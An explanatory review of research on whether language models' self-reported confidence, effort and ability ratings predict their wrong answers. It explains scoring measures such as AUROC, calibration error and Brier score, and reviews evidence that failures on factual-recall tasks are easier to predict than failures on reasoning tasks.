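# Predicting language model failures from self-reports on recall and reasoning tasks

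## What models report about themselves and how the reports are scored

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are fluent whether right or wrong, so a user who does not already know the answer usually cannot tell which ones to distrust. Checking every answer by hand would defeat the purpose of asking. It takes less work to ask the model for a self-report, which is its own rating of how likely the answer is to be correct, how much effort it took, or how able the model was to solve the task.

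Self-reports need no access to the model's internals, so a hospital or bank using a closed model, whose developer keeps its inner workings private, can collect them by adding a line to the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) describe the obvious use, which is to spend limited verification time on the answers with low ratings. This works only if the wrong answers get the low ratings. Whether they do seems to depend on the kind of task, and studies from 2026 disagree about which kind is easier to predict failures on.

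### Recall tasks and reasoning tasks

In a recall task, the answer is a fact that the model either stored in training or did not. For example, a model that did not store the answer to "Who was the third president of the United States?" cannot work it out. In a reasoning task, the model has to work out the answer in several steps. The question "A train leaves at 9:40, travels for 95 minutes and stops twice for 12 minutes each; when does it arrive?" contains all the information needed to reach 11:39, and a wrong answer comes from a mistake in one of the steps.

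Many real questions require both recall and reasoning. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of 38 tasks, includes a set of questions on the periodic table in which half ask for an element straight from memory and half add a small manipulation. Answering a doctor's question about treating a patient with several illnesses requires remembering drug doses and reasoning about how the illnesses interact. Recall and reasoning are better thought of as the ends of a range, and anyone who sorts tasks into two groups has to make some debatable decisions about those in the middle.

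### Kinds of self-report

Most research uses stated confidence (often called verbalised confidence), a self-report of how likely the answer is to be correct. The model may give a number from 0 to 100 or pick from a list of phrases. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and converted them to probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. As the title indicates, these numbers may partly measure the model's commitment to an answer rather than the probability that it is correct.

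Effort and ability ratings are newer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the model, on a scale of 1 to 10, "how much effort did you expend to answer the provided question", and had it rate its ability to solve the task on the same scale. They asked about effort expended rather than effort required because the effort required would reflect the task's difficulty but not the model's competence. Since high effort suggests a wrong answer, they reversed the effort scale before scoring it. They put the confidence question last to keep it from influencing the other ratings. They leave open whether a program expends effort in any ordinary sense and ask only whether the rating predicts errors.

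Timing matters too. A pre-answer report comes before the model attempts the question, a post-answer report after it has answered. The prompts in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) show the difference plainly. For the pre-answer report the model sees only the question, with an instruction not to solve it; for the post-answer report it sees the question together with its own answer, with an instruction not to solve it again. *CALIBER* (2026) puts the distinction in terms of information. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the model's written reasoning, $\hat{y}$ for its answer, and $c=1$ if the answer is correct. Then the two reports estimate

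$$P(c=1 \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

If a model answers a question correctly in seven out of ten attempts, its ideal pre-answer report is 70% every time, but its ideal post-answer report is 100% for each of the seven correct answers and 0% for each of the three incorrect ones. A model could be excellent at one kind of report and poor at the other.

The wording of the prompt also affects the ratings. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again with two reworded prompts, one of which asked for the chance of being wrong. The ratings shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and the prompt, and the rewording alone moved the ratings of between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

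### Signals that are not self-reports

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out a problem with using these probabilities as a confidence score: they apply to a string of words, not to the claim the words express. If a true claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method called P(True), which shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability the model assigns to "True". But this method still needs token probabilities, which many closed models do not expose.

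A model's stated confidence carries some information beyond its token probabilities, at least in the models studied by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* examined the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B, and found that a representation of confidence forms at the line break right after the answer. The model later retrieves this representation when it writes a rating. When the researchers replaced the activity at that line break in a high-confidence answer with activity from a low-confidence one, the rating fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. The representation also accounted for much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities did not explain.

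Another option is to put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. This repeated sampling takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and its usefulness varies a great deal. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that taking five samples raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law questions. AUROC measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Meyer and colleagues tried sampling on 99 trivia questions and got 0.765 and 0.790 for two current models, well below the 0.956 and 0.937 they got from stated confidence. For four of one model's nine errors, three extra samples all gave the same wrong answer. Plausibly, an arithmetic slip tends to come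 out differently each time while a false memory comes out the same, though the two studies are three years apart and used very different models.

Finally, researchers can train probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. This requires access to those activations. Probes did better than stated confidence in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026).

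### Scoring a self-report

Ratings can be good in two separate ways. They can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination), and they can match the actual success rate (calibration).

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the better rating, with a tie counting as half. Only the order of the ratings matters. From here on, the predictability of failures on a task means how well the available self-reports separate failures from successes, measured by AUROC unless stated otherwise.

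Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Because ECE hides the direction of the error, many researchers also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

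The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. It rewards both virtues at once, and a standard decomposition pulls them apart again:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + a(1-a).$$

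Here $k$ indexes the distinct ratings, $a_k$ is the share correct among answers with rating $p_k$, and $a$ is overall accuracy. Resolution is high when answers with different ratings have very different success rates. The last term depends only on overall accuracy, so changing the ratings doesn't affect it.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
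|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model A's confidence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B's confidence | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A ranks its answers very well but is far too confident. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 100% ranks above all four wrong ones, which gives 12. Each of the three right answers at 90% ranks above three wrong ones and ties with answer 7, which gives 3.5 apiece, or 10.5. The AUROC is therefore 22.5/24, or about 0.94. For calibration, all three answers at 100% are right, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. At 90%, three out of four are right, a gap of 15 points. At 80%, none of the three is right, a gap of 80 points.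 Weighted by bin size, the gaps give an ECE of (3 × 0 + 4 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.80)/10 = 0.30.

Model B gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its ratings are useless for finding the errors. Yet model B has the better Brier score, 0.240 against 0.276 for model A. In the decomposition, resolution lowers model A's score by 0.165, but calibration error raises it by 0.201. Both terms are zero for model B.

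Model A's fault is also much easier to fix. An operator who has graded some earlier answers can relabel the ratings, changing 90% to 75% and 80% to 0%. On these ten answers, that lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.075, and leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order is the same. These figures overstate the improvement, because the labels were fitted to the same answers they are scored on. Relabelling can't help model B, because its ratings don't distinguish one answer from another. Discrimination is therefore the first property to check when the goal is to catch failures.

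Both patterns occur in real models. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but because its ratings were all the same, they could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. Meyer and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to rate its answers in a second step, after the answers were fixed. The model ranked its answers well (AUROC 0.920), but its ratings were too low, averaging 77.6% against an accuracy of 90.9%.

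Effort and ability ratings, such as 7 out of 10 for effort, are not probabilities, so AUROC can be computed from them directly but ECE and the Brier score cannot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues standardised the ratings and used the results as stand-ins for probabilities, so any claim about how well calibrated effort is depends partly on that conversion.

All these scores also depend on a correct answer key. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic grading had marked wrong, and found that several were right. For one question, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. A confident right answer that is marked wrong counts as overconfidence, and when a model makes fewer than ten errors in all, a few such cases can substantially change its scores.

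### History: the work of 2022–2024

The methods and much of the vocabulary come from studies of models that are now obsolete. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied whether language models can predict their own correctness. They worked mostly with models trained only to predict text, with up to 52 billion parameters, and found that token probabilities matched success rates well on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. They also trained models to estimate, before producing an answer, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia alone, this estimate reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on GSM8K. In early experiments they had the model write the estimate as a percentage, but they saw no major gains and set the idea aside, though they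 thought it worth returning to.

Lin and colleagues pursued that idea the same year by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They trained it to state its actual success rate on each type of problem as its confidence, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence scored better than token probabilities (a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.374). On multiplication and division, it scored worse than token probabilities (0.155 against 0.104) and no better than giving the same confidence for every question. Lin and colleagues expected that models would need this sort of training before their stated confidence was very informative.

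Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that prompting was often enough to get well-calibrated confidence from the next generation of models. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer and tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. On the trivia set TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for probabilities estimated from repeated samples, though the sampled probabilities did slightly better on a measure of ranking. Xiong and colleagues were less optimistic that same year. Across eight sets of questions, most of them reasoning tasks, ratings clustered between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and GPT-4's average AUROC was 0.627. Better prompts reduced the ECE but did little for discrimination. Xiong and colleagues suspected that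 the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of question. Tian and colleagues tested only factual recall and left open whether their results would hold for reasoning.

Later work found that models' overconfidence depends on the difficulty of the test. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The excess came from hard tests such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and school reading comprehension, all the models but the smallest were underconfident.

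## The case that recall failures are easier to predict

In May 2026, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own answers separate right answers from wrong ones better on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks. They tested 12 models on 38 tasks and collected seven self-ratings for every answer. The models, prompt and ratings were the same for both kinds of task, as a fair comparison requires. The difference remained even when they used the rating that worked best for each task. The 2023 studies by Tian, Xiong and their colleagues did not allow a fair comparison because each covered mainly one kind of task.

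### The models and tasks

Three of the models were closed (GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and nine were open, ranging from DeepSeek V3.2 down to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers wanted to imitate ordinary use, in which a general-purpose assistant receives many kinds of questions that nobody has labeled in advance. Their tasks therefore cover eight domains: coding, mathematics, science, multilingual reasoning, understanding the world, understanding people, traditional language-processing exercises such as simplifying a headline, and tasks on which language models often fail.

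The tasks are divided into a standard set and a hard set, each averaging about 400 questions per domain. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and vary widely in difficulty. The models averaged 94% on recognising what a user wants from a short request, 24% on finding a checkmate in one move, and 4% on guessing the pronunciation of a Japanese character from a picture made of keyboard symbols. The hard tasks come from newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 21% on its mathematics questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4%.

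The most important hard recall task is AA-Omniscience, a test of obscure facts from business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, such as the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The researchers used 500 of its questions, and five of the six main models answered fewer than a quarter correctly.

### The seven ratings

The ratings come from appraisal theory, the psychological theory that emotions arise from how people evaluate their situation, such as how much effort it demands and whether they can cope with it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected that confidence alone did not fully describe a model's reliability. Appraisal theory already divides self-evaluation into parts, and they expected different parts to be informative for different tasks.

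The ratings of effort, understanding and ability concern competence, and all three have counterparts in research on how people judge their own thinking. Effort resembles the mental load in cognitive load theory, which is based on the limited capacity of human working memory. Ability resembles the "feeling of knowing", a person's sense that an answer is somewhere in memory. Understanding matters because readers often believe they have understood a text when they haven't. Another three ratings concern feelings: how pleasant the task was, whether it helped or hindered the model's goals, and how it affected the model's self-esteem. The seventh rating, confidence, is the standard of comparison.

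Research on people gave no strong reason to expect that effort ratings would predict failures best. The paper cites a study of short logic tasks in which people's confidence predicted their accuracy better than their effort ratings did, though effort ratings better predicted how long they took.

A single prompt presents the task, asks the model to describe what it felt while solving it, and then asks for the ratings on scales from 1 to 10. The model has to return everything in one structured block with the answer first, so it reports on the task after answering. The prompt labels the ends of each scale. For ability, 1 means "absolutely unable to solve the task" and 10 means great ability to solve it. The prompt doesn't define ability, effort or self-esteem any further, because the researchers wanted to see how each model interprets the words by default.

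They also checked that the ratings were more than noise. Four of the models repeated a sample of tasks, giving their ratings in phrases such as "to a moderate extent" instead of numbers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the two formats scored 0.78 to 0.89 for effort and 0.86 to 0.95 for ability, but only about 0.55 to 0.61 for self-esteem. When the same models gave one rating per prompt instead of seven at once, agreement was at least 0.88 for confidence and all the competence ratings.

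In most of the larger models, confidence and the competence ratings moved together, effort moved in the opposite direction, and the three ratings of feelings formed a separate group. In the three smallest models, all seven ratings moved together, including effort, which suggests that these models were not using the scales sensibly.

### Which rating predicts failure best

The best predictor was usually a model's rating of effort or ability, and seldom its confidence. On the standard tasks, replacing confidence with each model's best single rating raised AUROC by an average of 0.101 for the closed models and 0.084 for the open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 0.067 and 0.089. But when the researchers scored each subject domain separately, confidence was the best predictor more often than any other rating for two closed models, GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

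A rating could beat confidence and still carry much the same information. To see how much each one added, the researchers used logistic regression to predict whether each answer was correct, first from confidence alone and then from confidence plus one other rating. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ is the log-likelihood of the actual right and wrong outcomes under the regression, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}$ is their log-likelihood if every answer gets the same probability of being correct. The result is 0 when the ratings don't improve the predictions and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect, though 0.2 counts as an excellent fit. Adding effort ratings to confidence ratings raised this value by up to 0.11 on the standard tasks and 0.14 on the hard ones.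 The largest gains were for open models. For the closed models, the gains were below 0.05 on the standard tasks, but on the hard tasks ability ratings added 0.115 for Claude.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would make confidence predict failure as well as other self-reports do. On a sample of the standard tasks, they tried three prompts from earlier work, which told the model to reason step by step, to rate each step separately, or to list four guesses with a confidence for each. For GPT-5.2 mini, confidence reached an AUROC of 0.88 with the step ratings and 0.89 with the four guesses, against 0.89 for a plain ability rating. For the two open models in this test, the better prompts helped a good deal, but confidence still predicted failure much less well than effort, which reached 0.89 for Qwen and 0.83 for Llama.

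One reason for effort's advantage is that models overuse the top of the confidence scale. Across all the models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, and confidence can't rank the answers that share a 10. Only 6.0% of effort ratings were at the equivalent point, 1 out of 10. Confidence had a higher AUROC on tasks where it varied more (a rank correlation of 0.32). For effort the correlation was close to zero (0.04), so effort ratings were useful even on tasks where they varied little.

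Effort ratings also gave less optimistic estimates of accuracy than confidence ratings did, once the researchers had converted the ratings into stand-ins for probabilities. On the hard tasks, confidence exceeded accuracy in every model, by between 20 and 63 percentage points. The estimates based on effort ranged from 6 points below accuracy to 28 points above it.

The ratings of feelings predicted little. In the larger models, none reached an AUROC of 0.65, and adding any one of them to confidence barely improved prediction. They did better in some of the small models, but in those models all the ratings rose and fell together. A plain average of all seven ratings gave a lower AUROC than confidence alone, by 0.07 to 0.12 on average depending on the kind of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Gradient boosting, which learned from graded answers how much weight to give each rating, instead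 raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 and relied most on effort.

### Sorting tasks by the thinking they require

The subject of a task did not explain which rating would work best on it. Among the standard tasks, confidence came first most often for understanding people, understanding the world and the known failures. Among the hard tasks, it came first for coding, mathematics and multilingual reasoning. The researchers therefore regrouped the tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using five schemes:

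- **Cognitive process**, from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification used in education: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate or create.
- **Type of knowledge**: factual, conceptual (principles and how ideas relate), procedural (methods) or metacognitive (knowledge about one's own thinking).
- **Dual-process theory**: System 1, which is fast and automatic, or System 2, which is slow and deliberate.
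- **Type of reasoning**: deductive, causal, mathematical, commonsense and several others, or none if the task needs only retrieval from memory.
- **Type of answer**: objective or subjective.

Three stronger models that were not among the twelve (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) acted as judges and sorted the tasks. For each scheme, each judge read descriptions of the categories and the task, along with one example question, and replied with a label. The researchers used the majority label. Some tasks have several parts with their own labels, so the judges sorted 45 items in all. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges gave three different labels in twelve cases, eight of them about the type of reasoning, and the researchers settled those by hand.

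The instructions for System 1 and System 2 come close to the distinction between recall and reasoning. The judges had to assign a task that involves both to System 1 if a model would probably fail because it lacked the knowledge, and to System 2 if a model with the knowledge would still go wrong in the reasoning. In practice, System 1 is a broad group of 25 items that includes judging the sentiment of a hotel review and choosing the moral of a fable.

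Two other categories are narrower, so the evidence on recall comes from only a few tasks. The "none/retrieval" category contains AA-Omniscience and the two sets of periodic-table questions. The factual knowledge category contains those three tasks and one on spotting anachronisms, such as a soldier speaking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima. The researchers dropped any category with a single task, including "remember" from Bloom's taxonomy.

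Effort was usually the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while ability or confidence was better on recall tasks. The table gives the AUROC for selected categories, with the answers of all twelve models pooled.

| Category | Confidence | Effort | Best single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.642 | 0.698 | 0.698 (effort) |
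| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| System 1 | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| System 2 | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.665 | 0.723 | 0.723 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | 0.624 (effort) |
| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.600 (understanding) |

Effort ratings predict failure best overall, but they are the weakest of the three ratings on factual questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find this unsurprising because retrieving a fact correctly has no inherent connection with trying harder. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives that answer as easily as someone else gives the right one.

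The other ratings do not make up for the weaker signal on reasoning either. When each model was scored separately, the best single rating averaged 0.878 on the retrieval tasks and 0.633 on mathematical reasoning. Combining all seven ratings by logistic regression raised these averages to 0.885 and 0.691, leaving a gap of 0.194.

These figures are imperfect for comparing types of task because each category mixes answers from several tasks. If a model reports more effort on a hard task than on an easy one, reported effort will help to separate right answers from wrong ones across the category, even if it cannot identify the errors within either task. In the table, the figures for System 1 and System 2 are almost equal. To compare the types more directly, the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each model on each task.

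### The gap between types of task

They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model suited to data in which the same language models appear many times. They fitted it once for each of the five schemes:

$$\text{AUROC}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{c}_i + \gamma\,\overline{\text{acc}}_{ij} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The left-hand side is the highest AUROC that any of the seven ratings reached for model $j$ on task $i$. It can therefore use the effort rating for reasoning tasks and the ability or confidence rating for recall tasks.

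On the right, $\beta_0$ is the baseline for the reference category, the largest in the scheme. The vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ marks the task's category with zeros and ones, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ holds the main results, the differences between each category and the reference. The next term accounts for difficulty, where $\overline{\text{acc}}_{ij}$ is the share of the task's questions that the model answered correctly and $\gamma$ is the effect of that share on AUROC. The term $u_j$ raises or lowers all of a model's scores together, because some models give better self-reports on every task. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the variation that remains unexplained.

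In the scheme for types of reasoning, the starting level for commonsense tasks is 0.626, retrieval adds 0.134, and $\gamma$ is 0.029. If a typical model answers half the questions correctly on each task, its predicted AUROC is 0.626 + 0.5 × 0.029, or about 0.64, on a commonsense task and about 0.77 on a retrieval task. For Claude, which had the best self-reports of the twelve models, both figures would be 0.055 higher.

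| Scheme | Reference category (starting level) | Compared category | Difference in AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reasoning | Commonsense (0.626) | None/retrieval | +0.134 | <0.001 |
| | | Analogical | +0.030 | 0.137 |
| | | Causal | +0.022 | 0.187 |
| | | Deductive | +0.010 | 0.568 |
| | | Mathematical | +0.004 | 0.863 |
| | | Linguistic | −0.002 | 0.904 |
| Type of knowledge | Conceptual (0.644) | Factual | +0.085 | <0.001 |
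| | | Procedural | +0.008 | 0.518 |
| Dual process | System 1 (0.679) | System 2 | −0.040 | <0.001 |
| Cognitive process | Analyse (0.633) | Create | +0.069 | 0.010 |
| | | Evaluate | +0.044 | 0.003 |
| | | Apply | +0.011 | 0.494 |
| | | Understand | +0.006 | 0.680 |
| Type of answer | Objective (0.645) | Subjective | −0.027 | 0.024 |

The 0.134 advantage for retrieval is larger than the 0.106 gap between the models with the best and worst self-reports. On these figures, how far to trust the ratings depends more on whether a question calls for retrieval or reasoning than on which of the twelve models answered it.

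Retrieval also has an advantage over every kind of reasoning. The other five categories in that scheme are all within 0.03 of commonsense, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The advantage shrinks as the categories broaden, from 0.134 for retrieval to 0.085 for factual knowledge and 0.040 for System 1 over System 2. This would be expected if the advantage comes from recall and the broader categories include other tasks that dilute it.

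Grouping the tasks by Bloom's taxonomy supports this case less clearly. Prediction works well in the "evaluate" category, which contains AA-Omniscience and a task on recognising unanswerable questions. But it works even better in the "create" category, which consists of two programming tasks and one on rewriting scientific headlines, even though writing a program isn't really recall.

Recall failures do not seem to be easier to predict simply because the recall tasks were easier. The accuracy term controls for this, and its effect was not significant in any of the five schemes, ranging from −0.001 to +0.037. AA-Omniscience was also one of the harder tasks for most of the models. The researchers separately tested whether the ratings reflect more than how difficult a question looks from outside.

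Difficulty did matter among the reasoning tasks. When the researchers refitted the regression without the retrieval tasks, the effect of accuracy rose to 0.059 and became significant (p = 0.012), while the type of reasoning still made no significant difference. The effect of accuracy is modest, as a task that a model gets right 90% of the time would have an AUROC only about 0.03 higher than one it gets right 40% of the time.

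### Similar evidence from exam questions

A larger set of models shows a weaker pattern in the same direction. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. The questions fell into six groups of 250. The average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (0.750), followed by factual recall (0.703), social and moral subjects (0.697), the humanities (0.688), natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655).

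As in the 38-task study, difficulty does not seem to explain the order. The applied questions had the highest AUROC despite having the lowest accuracy, 83%. The top and bottom of the order were also stable. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning was among the bottom two in 93% of the samples.

The difference between factual recall and formal reasoning is less certain. It is 0.048, which is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of pairs compared (p = 0.32). Factual recall had the higher AUROC in 20 of the 33 models and formal reasoning in 12, including six of the eight Claude models, with one tie. Cacioli warns against reading much into any one model's results, because they changed considerably when calculated on different halves of the questions. Questions in the applied group, which did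 best, may also require some reasoning, for example about a legal case or a patient. The study therefore offers good evidence that confidence is less informative on formal and scientific questions than on professional ones, but only suggestive evidence that it is less informative on reasoning than on recall.

### A possible ceiling on reasoning tasks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that some types of task are inherently less predictable than others. In their view, the main divide is between retrieval and reasoning, and predictability among reasoning tasks depends on difficulty. They argue that there seems to be a limit to how well a model can assess its own reasoning, even with the best available rating.

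They caution that nearly all their tasks have a definite correct answer, so the results may not carry over to essays, advice or long conversations, where quality is a matter of degree. Their ratings also come from one psychological theory, and they used only part of it. Other ratings, such as novelty or responsibility for the outcome, might give different results. And since no people did the same tasks and gave the same ratings, the study can't show whether human self-assessment has a similar gap.

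They leave the cause of the ceiling open and suggest three possibilities. The first is that the reasoning itself is uncertain. If several steps of an argument are only probable, the model may have no information that would settle whether the conclusion is right, and then no rating could reveal it. The second is that models have a limited ability to monitor a long computation. A signal of doubt at one step might be lost before the model rates its final answer. The third is a deeper difference in how models represent recall and reasoning. A model might have an internal signal for whether it has stored a fact but no comparable signal for whether an argument is sound.

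Cacioli similarly hypothesizes that a professional question often depends on a specific piece of knowledge, whose presence or absence may leave a clear internal trace, whereas on a formal problem a model can take plausible steps and still reach a wrong answer. Neither study examined the models' internal activity. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose doing so for each type of task, partly to find out whether the ceiling is fixed or training could raise it.

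## Why a model might sense a missing fact better than a faulty argument

The explanations that Bhattacharyya, Cacioli and their colleagues suggest for the recall advantage assume that a model has some internal trace of whether it has stored a fact. Other researchers have found such a trace, though it shows whether a subject is familiar more reliably than whether the answer will be right. Two further explanations do not need a trace. Luck may affect a long piece of work more than it affects the retrieval of a fact, and one bad step is hard to notice among many good ones.

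### A direction that predicts success on facts

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) examined models' activations after they had read a question but before they had written any of the answer. At each layer of a model, the activations form a list of several thousand numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. The researchers averaged the points for questions the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{right}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{wrong}}$). The line from the second average to the first is a direction, and the score of a new question with activations $h$ is its position along that line:

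$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages.

They learned a direction from TriviaQA for each of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested it on five other sets of questions. Three sets were factual: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a given Olympic gold medal. The other two were plain arithmetic and GSM8K word problems. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence before answering, and they trained a separate predictor on only the wording of the TriviaQA questions. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

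| Questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Predictor using only the wording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Bare arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

A predictor that used only the wording of the questions could predict success on trivia, but it worked much less well on other facts. The direction carried over better, so it probably reflects something about the model as well as the topic. The researchers needed only 160 trivia questions to learn a usable version of it. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know", without being told to, tended to lie at the low end of the direction. On GSM8K, however, the direction's predictions were close to chance, no matter how many trivia questions the researchers used.

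This looks like strong evidence that the signal covers facts and not reasoning, but the arithmetic result doesn't fit. The direction worked well on questions such as 531 times 955, and a model is unlikely to have stored the product of every pair of three-digit numbers.

The near-chance result on GSM8K comes from word problems answered without written reasoning, and may not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. The examples in the prompt gave only a final number, and the models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved more than 90% when told to reason step by step.

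The activations do contain information about success in maths, but a direction learned from trivia seems to miss it. Choosing the layer that worked best for GSM8K raised the AUROC to between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), probes trained on maths problems mostly exceeded 0.7.

Probes sometimes fail to transfer even from one set of facts to another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one factual set, tested them on others, and measured how far they beat always guessing the more common outcome. In a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of that margin on the new sets. In a Gemma and a Qwen model, they did worse on average than the guess. A probe's failure to transfer from trivia to maths is therefore weak evidence that success at trivia and success at maths differ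 in nature.

### Known and unknown names

More detailed work on the models' internals suggests what the signal for facts might be. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of small Gemma models down into features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

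Across all four types of entity, some features in the middle layers responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity features responded to the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

These features also influence the model's behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the entity.

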